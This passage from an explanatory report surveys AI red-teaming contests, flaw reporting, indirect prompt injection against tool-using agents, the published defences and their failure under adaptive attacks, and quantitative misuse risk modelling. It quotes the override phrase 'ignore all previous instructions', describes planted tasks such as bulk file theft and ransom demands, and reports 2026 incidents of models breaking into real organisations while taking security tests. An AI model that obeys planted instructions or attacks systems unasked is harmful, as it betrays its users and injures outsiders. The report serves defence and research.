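Security experience helped the team much less with harmful content. A traditional vulnerability is usually reproducible, and an engineer can explain it and rate its severity. A harmful answer may not recur when the tester repeats the prompt, and nobody can say exactly why it appeared or which similar prompts would produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same words on purpose. A threat model that starts from a list of attackers would omit the accidental user.

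Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, its open-source software, to send many variants of a prompt and estimate how often each failure recurs. A second language model scores the replies. This scoring works for hate speech but is less reliable in medicine or weapons science, so the team brings in specialists to judge those answers. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well. All three languages have plenty of text online, however, and refusals may carry over less well to languages with little. The testers also need support because they read disturbing material all day.

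The red team only finds problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Microsoft describes red teaming as a first step, after which other groups measure and manage the risks. That division of labour may explain why the paper doesn't report how many flaws the team found, how serious they were or how many the product teams fixed. Its case studies show that the testers can find real faults, but it gives no figures on whether the products became safer as a result.

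### The 2023 contest

AI Village had the idea for a public contest at DEF CON in 2022, where visitors enjoyed breaking an image generator at a demonstration table. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes what followed. When ChatGPT came out, people posted jailbreaks all over social media, and the AI companies' lawyers and publicists assumed that the hackers wanted to join in. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the contest. A trial with community-college students and the support of the White House's science office brought the companies back, on the condition that the organisers hide which company had made each model and that findings stay private for six months.

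Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called the DEF CON event the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The 2,244 participants included 220 students whom SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in from 18 states. Each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

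The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, describe tasks ranging from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to invent a US law, contradict itself or excuse forced child labour. Contestants submitted conversations for grading when they thought they had succeeded. Several misinformation tasks required a falsehood that graders could check on Wikipedia, but other tasks required more judgement. At a rehearsal at Howard University, one organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions and concluded that final grading needed more than one person.

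The conversation counts below come from the slides, and the success rates come from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bad maths | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented geography | 1,069 | 61% |
| Legal misinformation | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
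| Calling one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The last column shows the percentage of submissions that graders accepted, not the percentage of all conversations. Contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted only the 6,384 they believed had worked. Graders accepted 2,702, which is 42% of submissions but only 15% of conversations. (The slides give 45.39%, which would fit about 5,950 submissions, so the organisers may have left some out.) The 76% for maths therefore partly reflects how easily a contestant can tell that a sum is wrong before submitting it, and does not mean that the models got three sums in four wrong.

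The most reliable approach the organisers identified was to ask a question containing a false assumption, such as that Qatar is the world's biggest iron producer, and let the model elaborate. Telling the model to ignore all previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Accounts differ on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted well-known versions, such as pretending to be a kindly grandmother, while the report's summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), counts role-play among the most successful strategies. Perhaps developers had trained the models to resist the well-known scripts but not role-play in general. The summary also warns that people who share their opinions while chatting naturally with a model may unintentionally lead it to tell them what they want to hear.

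The organisers could not say which company's model was safest. The published data don't identify the vendors, and the systems weren't comparable, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra filters. AI Village later conceded, in its announcement *Generative Red Team 3*, that the 2023 contest had found no previously unknown flaws.

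The format probably contributed to that. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including this contest and Microsoft's testing of its Bing chatbot. Crowds with a time limit tended to concentrate on risks where success came easily, so harder ones could go untested. Expert teams had fewer limits and explored risks in more detail. At DEF CON, the three most popular tasks took up 31% of the conversations and overcorrection took up 1%, which fits this pattern, although the points on offer may also have influenced what people chose.

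A public contest can have other purposes. Those given in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) include making people aware of how these systems fail and bringing in the concerns of the communities they affect. The 2023 event plausibly did some of that for its participants, and the organisers also showed that rival companies would agree to a joint test.

### The 2024 sequel

For 2024 the organisers borrowed from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its software. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the result "less flashy and more procedural". The only target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model, WildGuard, to filter harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people filed 200 reports over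 two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

To earn a bounty, a contestant had to find a "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Contestants were in effect testing the card's claims, which were deliberately exaggerated to give them plenty to contradict.

A single bad answer seldom contradicts a model card. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prize-winner's account, gives the example of a claim that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A model that just meets this claim fails on one question in 20, so anyone who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). One failure is therefore no evidence against the card.

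Sample size matters as much as the failure rate. Two failures in 20 is a rate of 10%, double the card's limit, but a model with a true failure rate of 5% would fail at least twice in 20 attempts 26% of the time. Twenty failures in 200 is also 10%, but the same model would fail that often only about 0.3% of the time. The judges therefore asked for hundreds of samples for the larger bounties. They told the prize-winner, who had submitted eight prompts, to submit 20 different ones.

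These calculations assume that the questions are a fair sample of the kind the card describes. A hacker who tries 1,000 prompts and submits only the 20 that worked has shown much less. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, judges therefore considered how contestants had chosen and altered their data as well as how much they had, and the contest software logged every prompt and reply so that contestants could not hide failures. The judges also checked whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour. If one did, they set a higher standard of proof, which gave contestants a reason to look for something the developers had not tested.

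Many of the hackers were used to proving a vulnerability by demonstrating it once, and they were frustrated at having to show a systematic failure. During the first day, the judges added a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside the $500 prize for a systematic failure. Contestants began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by evening the judges had stopped paying for them. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the change, then learned to build a statistical case and won $2,350. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley describes learning a similar lesson and resubmitting a report with nine more prompts and the percentage of incorrect answers.

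The CSET prize-winner also began with a jailbreak, then asked OLMo for help with laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" in food trucks. OLMo summarised the bill and gave it a number. The model card didn't mention legal advice, so the judges accepted that the model was unsuitable for a class of uses and added a warning.

McGregor and colleagues say that the warning substantially reduces the chance of harm from responsible users. That seems optimistic, because they give no evidence that users read model cards, and another Allen Institute document, which the contestants hadn't seen, already ruled out legal advice. OLMo itself continued to invent laws. The reports on WildGuard may prove more useful, because they contained jailbreaks that the developers had not accounted for. While processing them, the staff also discovered that they had connected the filter too permissively.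 When WildGuard flagged a request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer.

McGregor and colleagues compare checking each of the 200 reports to a small peer review, and the judges sent most reports back at the first stage. The judges could consult lawyers, but they had trouble grading reports in Japanese and Korean and stopped accepting languages other than English. AI Village thinks contestants did find novel failures this time, though still in formats that companies could not easily use in bulk. It also found that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty, and it planned a third event in which contestants would attack the evaluations.

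### Reporting flaws outside a contest

Contestants at DEF CON had permission to attack the models, but a researcher who sends the same prompts without permission may break the company's terms of service and lose the account, or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities, and to promise not to close their accounts. Its most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves at the time. Somebody has to judge intent, because a researcher and a criminal can type the same prompt, but a company that the findings might embarrass has a conflict of interest.

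Permission is of little use if nobody receives the report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and repeated a complaint that Longpre and others had made in 2025, that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. Many researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels at all. The survey includes four channels that AI companies run:

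| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No | 6–9 |

Companies have evidently adopted the bug-report form, but mostly for security problems. The winning report from 2024 would be hard to place in this table. Safety engineers would call it a hazard, and by the survey's classification none of the four channels accepts hazards. It wasn't a vulnerability in the usual security sense because it involved no attacker, and it wasn't an incident because nobody had yet come to harm. The survey's main comparison leaves out legal protection, so it doesn't show whether companies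 have made the promises that researchers asked for in 2024.

In response, Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It accepts reports of hazards as well as vulnerabilities and incidents, and can send one report to several developers and public databases. That would help a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on many companies' models and would otherwise have to report it to each company separately. In the consultation, researchers wanted a short form, while developers wanted to know the exact model, its version and how the researcher had accessed it. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, compared with 53 on the MITRE ATLAS form.

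OLMo's model card gave the hackers a public claim to test, which the form can't supply. McGregor and colleagues note that developers usually publish benchmark scores, which don't by themselves define how a system should behave. A researcher who finds a 10% failure rate in such a system can report the number but has no stated limit to compare it with.

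## Attacks on AI agents that use tools

The DEF CON judges had trouble deciding what counts as a flaw, partly because a chatbot only produces text. Flaws are easier to identify in an agent that can send e-mail or move money, because a program can check whether a payment went out. Researchers can therefore test agents in bulk and assume, as security engineers do, that an attacker will study the defence and adapt to it. Most published defences for language models had been tested only against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones, and they did much worse against attacks designed to beat them.

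### How data become commands

Prompt injection works because an agent reads its user's request and outside material, such as an e-mail, as one stream of text. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking, when the hostile instructions are in the outside material. The user and the agent are both victims of an indirect attack, so it is a different problem from agents attacking outside systems themselves, as happened in 2026.

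Websites that query databases in a language called SQL have long had a similar flaw. If the expenses application inserts an employee's text directly into an SQL command, an attacker can enter text that ends the search and starts a new command. AppSec Adventures' *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025) identifies the parameterised query as the clean fix. The application sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the employee's text separately. The command's structure is already set, so the database can only treat the text as a value to look up.

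Language models have no equivalent of that gap. A developer can put tags around an e-mail and tell the model to ignore any orders inside them, but the model has to interpret the tags, the developer's instruction and the orders together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. He thinks the flaw may never go away completely. He advises defenders to concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

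### Eleven per cent becomes 81

The US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It tested an agent with AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates tools in four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and comes across a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's stock attacks.

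The strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. If the team chose the strongest attack by its test score, chance may have raised that figure slightly, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of 70 points. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

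CAISI also added more damaging planted tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address and copying the user's files in bulk. The average success rate across five tasks was 57%. That average gives sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger the same weight as stealing files and then demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

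CAISI's result came from a few professionals and one model. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public red-teaming competition with 44 scenarios, 22 models and a prize fund of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their stated policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one for every targeted behaviour on every model.

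| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in every category where the contest measured both. Perhaps developers had trained their models to resist malicious instructions from users but not from documents. The paper calculates the overall success rate of 12.7% per user session, and one session can apparently contain several attempts. The rate per attempt is only 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts.

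The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. Because these attacks had all worked before, the figures apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of them. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

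### Twelve defences, tested again

Many of the models attacked in the contest had no extra protection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In their method, an attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores how well each one works, and uses the scores to write better ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising prompts. A reinforcement-learning version also retrains the attacking model along the way, and a third version uses gradients. The team also ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants.

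The table shows results for eight of the defences:

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks in the prompt help the model tell trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
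| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | The agent runs again with a harmless request, and any repeated tool call raises an alarm | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's stock attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The remaining four defences also failed. The search attack succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios and the human contestants succeeded in all of them, although this compares one program with the combined efforts of many people.

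Even testing a defence against adaptive attacks does not guarantee that it is secure, since its designer may not try hard enough to break it. Researchers who work on image classifiers learned this earlier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence score, which a company would normally hide. These generous conditions are suitable for testing whether a defence can be broken at all. A company choosing a filter also needs to know how much harder the filter makes an attack, as the owner of Schneier's safe did. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

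Attacks that use fewer resources can still succeed. The AutoDojo attacker learns only whether an injection worked, and has six rounds to improve it. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Much of the protection therefore depended on the model behind the filter.

### Where models stood in 2026

Gray Swan's next contest covered only indirect attacks and set a stricter test for success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%)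 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the 2025 figures, but the contests used different models, tasks and denominators, so the drop doesn't measure progress.

Attacks transferred mostly from more resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the organisers' selection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A red team with limited time might therefore do best to attack the most resistant model first and then try the successful attacks on the others.

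Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas real attackers would often have to guess. But the rates are averaged over every contestant's attempts, so they can't be an upper bound for the best contestants. The paper identifies five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with only small changes, and in four of the five, a single person wrote every attack. One family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

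The contest now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between January and August 2026. It also describes a newer Gray Swan bug bounty for attacks on finished agent products, which should show the risk to customers better than tests of models on their own.

Anthropic published the most favourable results so far in July 2026, with Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures from the company's safety document for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

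| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The large differences suggest that some models are more vulnerable than others. But the test is not fully adaptive. According to TechFeed, it uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they are widely effective, in 28 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked strong against stock attacks until CAISI wrote new ones for it. The comparison also comes from one of the competitors, and outsiders have had little to check it against. In a survey of safety documents in spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5 and that Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.

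Anthropic reported no successful prompt injections against Opus 5 in 129 web browsing scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users meet, this result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. But they are not a random sample, and attackers will look for scenarios that Anthropic left out.

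### What a 2% success rate means

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds with a probability of about 87%. A developer who reports that a model blocks 98% of attacks has described a model that a patient attacker will probably beat. (Opus 5's 2.0% already covers 15 attempts. Its rate for one attempt is 0.2%.)

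Independence often fails, however, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every scenario has a 2% rate, or that one scenario in ten has a 20% rate and the rest have a rate of zero. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have broken about 87% of them in the first case and only 10% in the second.

Published results lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but much too high for 100, presumably because the attacks have already succeeded in the easy scenarios by then and the remaining ones are hard.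 CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with equal success rates would have raised it to almost 100%.

Repeated attempts can also succeed or fail almost independently of one another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and estimated that an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 99.6% of the time by varying the prompt and 93.6% of the time by resending the same one. The model is far weaker than current commercial ones, so its rates are a poor guide to theirs, but the gap shows why an attacker should vary the wording.

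An attacker who learns from each failure breaks the assumption in the opposite direction, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. A success rate from the first few attempts would therefore make the system look too safe. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a more direct measure that avoids the formula. It assigns eight teams of two AI agents to attack each scenario and reports the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the first *k* adaptive attempts. Its targets include Gemini 4 Argon and the open model Kimi K3.

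Even an attack's success rate on one attempt depends on who is attacking. Against Opus 4.5, the rate was 0.5% for all the attacks that contestants tried in Gray Swan's first contest for indirect attacks, 2.5% for the selected attacks that had beaten at least one model, and 4.7% in the benchmark of strong attacks. All three rates can be correct, but a buyer who sees only one can't tell whether the agent resists experts or only beginners.

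Many attackers don't need to hijack any particular agent. If someone sends a hostile e-mail to 100,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijackings is 200. That average stays the same if the agents' failures are correlated, but the actual number could then be far from 200. If all the agents run the same model, an attack may fail nearly everywhere or succeed in thousands of inboxes at once.

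### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Defenders can assume that some injections will work and limit the harm they can do. In an attack tree, a harmful hijacking is an AND node with three child conditions: the hostile text reaches the agent, the model obeys it, and the agent has the power to take the action the text calls for. Better training makes the second condition less likely, while taking away the power makes the third impossible and so prevents the harmful hijacking, however persuasive the text is. Security engineers call this least privilege, and a Federal Register notice (2026) from the US standards agency NIST lists it among the measures that organisations have begun to apply to agents.

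If an agent only summarises e-mail, ordinary code outside the model can block every message it tries to send. An agent asked to pay the bill in a particular file is harder to protect, because it needs the power to pay and must take the amount and payee from material that an attacker may have written. Some defences therefore track where each value came from. ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. CaMeL follows the flow of information to keep untrusted content from reaching a consequential action. Microsoft's FIDES takes a similar approach, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

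None of the 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* was of this kind, although five of Nasr's co-authors had helped to design CaMeL. Ma and colleagues tested several. On GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and between 15% and 33% of the time against the three strongest filters. Against Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, it succeeded 7.7% of the time. Against DRIFT, which works in a similar way, it succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the stock attack. DRIFT also asks a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

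DRIFT also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking, on four of the five models. It cut the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points. Filters also interfered with ordinary tasks, as PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the number completed by a quarter to a half. ROPE appears to offer the best trade-off between security and task completion here, but Ma also led the work on ROPE, so the result needs an independent test.

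Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack can't defeat ROPE or CaMeL as long as their policies are correct, which leaves the hard part to whoever writes the policies. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* shows why the approach is attractive. Its results for monitors outside the model stayed the same when it replaced assumed rates of obedience with measured ones, although it tested those monitors only in simulation.

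Restricting tools also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do with the tools it needs. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that sorts e-mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. An e-mail sorter has to be able to mark messages as read, so a list of permitted tools would not stop this. A rule about the origin of each value might, but only if someone had classified "mark as read" as a sensitive action.

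The trade-off is sharpest when users delegate most. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave for outside content to specify. With no defence, the stock attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user named no action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more precise kinds of request. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds. On many of the open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT did this by allowing only read-only tools, so the agent could read the to-do list but not carry out the tasks on it.

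## Threat models for frontier AI, and the test breaches of 2026

A hijacked agent does harm because an outsider planted an instruction. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, also have to plan for users who ask a model for help with an attack, and for models that attack somebody without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that the last of these had happened, when models taking security tests broke into real organisations.

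### From a threat model to a capability threshold

A misuse threat model describes an actor, a route and a harm. For example, a criminal gang (the actor) might break into a small company's network, spread through it, encrypt the files and demand a ransom (the route). The harm is the ransom plus the cost of repairs. The analyst asks what holds the gang back at each step. An AI model that finds passwords changes little if the gang can already buy stolen ones cheaply, but one that writes exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) could change a lot if the gang usually fails because no member can write a working one.

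The company sets a capability threshold at that step. Once tests show that a model can do the hard part reliably, the company must add safeguards it specified in advance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that these "if-then" rules don't measure the risk itself. A company that follows them can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the danger, or whether two capabilities that look harmless separately are dangerous together.

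Anthropic, for example, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and now also publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The roadmap's goals imply three kinds of adversary. Under "security", Anthropic plans for people who would steal, sabotage or manipulate its models. Under "safeguards", it plans for dangerous use of the models, including inside the company. Under "alignment", it aims to ensure that the models don't cause harm autonomously, so the company does count its own models as a possible source of attack.

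Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rates each threat model in words. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the 186 pages, two of the four ratings got worse, though neither went above "low". Misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

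Both problems weaken a threshold. A test that every new model passes can't measure how far a model exceeds the threshold, and a safeguard that the threshold requires may have a gap for most of a year. The report does cover models that the public can't use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the report revealed one more capable than Claude Mythos 5. This coverage matters because a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

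### Putting numbers on misuse

Murray and colleagues, a team led by SaferAI, tried to replace ratings such as "low" with estimates in dollars. They calculated the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They applied this formula to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

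To estimate the probability of success, they split each attack into steps taken from the 14 tactics in ATT&CK, and kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They rejected attack trees because a detailed tree describes one particular network, and data on particular networks are scarce.

In a simplified version, gangs make 50 attempts a year, and each attempt has four steps. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

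| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Run a malicious program | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread to other machines | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Encrypt the files and collect a ransom | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole attempt | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Expected successes in 50 attempts | 2 | 3 |

If each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected loss rises from $400,000 to $600,000 a year. The table also shows that a threshold belongs at the last step rather than the first. A model that made the last step certain would raise the expected successes to 8, while one that made the first step certain would raise them only to 2.5, because that step already works 80% of the time. For much the same reason, Murray and colleagues saved their experts some work by not asking about factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

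The Graph of Effort scores how much effort an attacker using AI needs to exploit a vulnerability. Mehra and colleagues score each of four steps from 0, when a ready-made AI tool exists, to 3, when an attacker couldn't even generate training data automatically. The overall score is the lowest of the four. They argue that a step which is easy with AI exposes the whole vulnerability. But an attacker has to complete every step, so the hardest one usually matters more. Under the minimum rule, one ready-made tool for scouting targets gives a vulnerability the lowest possible score, even if the other steps are hard.

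SaferAI based its numbers for the world without AI on past incidents, industry and police data, and expert review. For the world with AI, the team used two benchmarks to link a model's test scores to its usefulness to criminals: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounties. Experts estimated, for instance, how likely a gang would be to complete a step if it had a model that could solve a given puzzle and all the easier ones.

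The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, then estimated again after a workshop where they discussed their differences. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five expert personas simulated with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

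A Bayesian network combines the estimates in a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark score is the root, and the probability of each attack step depends on that score and on success at the previous step. A program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts were.

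In the models, expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI systems of October 2025. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Losses were higher again with systems able to solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and AI didn't consistently help beginners more than experts, or experts more than beginners. The tactics that gained most were initial access, execution of malicious code, and "impact", ATT&CK's name for the final damage.

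The phishing result needs caution because neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, need even more caution. In both, the expected loss fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts said that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which alone can lower an average.

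The formula they used for quantities such as damage shows how. It calculates the mean as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *b* the highest and *m* the most likely. A most likely loss of 10 with a range from 1 to 100 has a mean of 23.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the expected loss falls by more than half, to about 10.8.

### How far to trust the product

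As in the inspection robot's attack tree, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose half the networks in the toy case are badly defended, so that the third step succeeds with probability 0.7 and the fourth with probability 0.45. In the other half, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.25, and multiplying them gives 0.10. But the true chance of completing both steps is the average of 0.7 × 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.05, which is 0.16. This raises the expected number of successes from 2 to 3.2, a larger change than the AI model made.

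An expert who understands this will answer 0.4 for the fourth step, since most attackers who get that far are in a badly defended network. SaferAI did ask experts to assume success at the previous step, but that is enough only if success at that step implies success at all the earlier ones. The experts also had to give one figure for a tactic that an attacker might use several times in one attack, even though a second use is often easier than the first.

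Errors in the estimates multiply too. If all four probabilities in the toy case are 20% too high, the true number of successes is about 1, and if they are all 20% too low, it is about 4.9. The ratio between the two columns is more reliable, because an error that affects both cancels out. But the ratio depends on the 0.6, the figure with the least evidence. If the true value with AI were 0.45, the successes would rise to 2.25 and most of the supposed effect would disappear.

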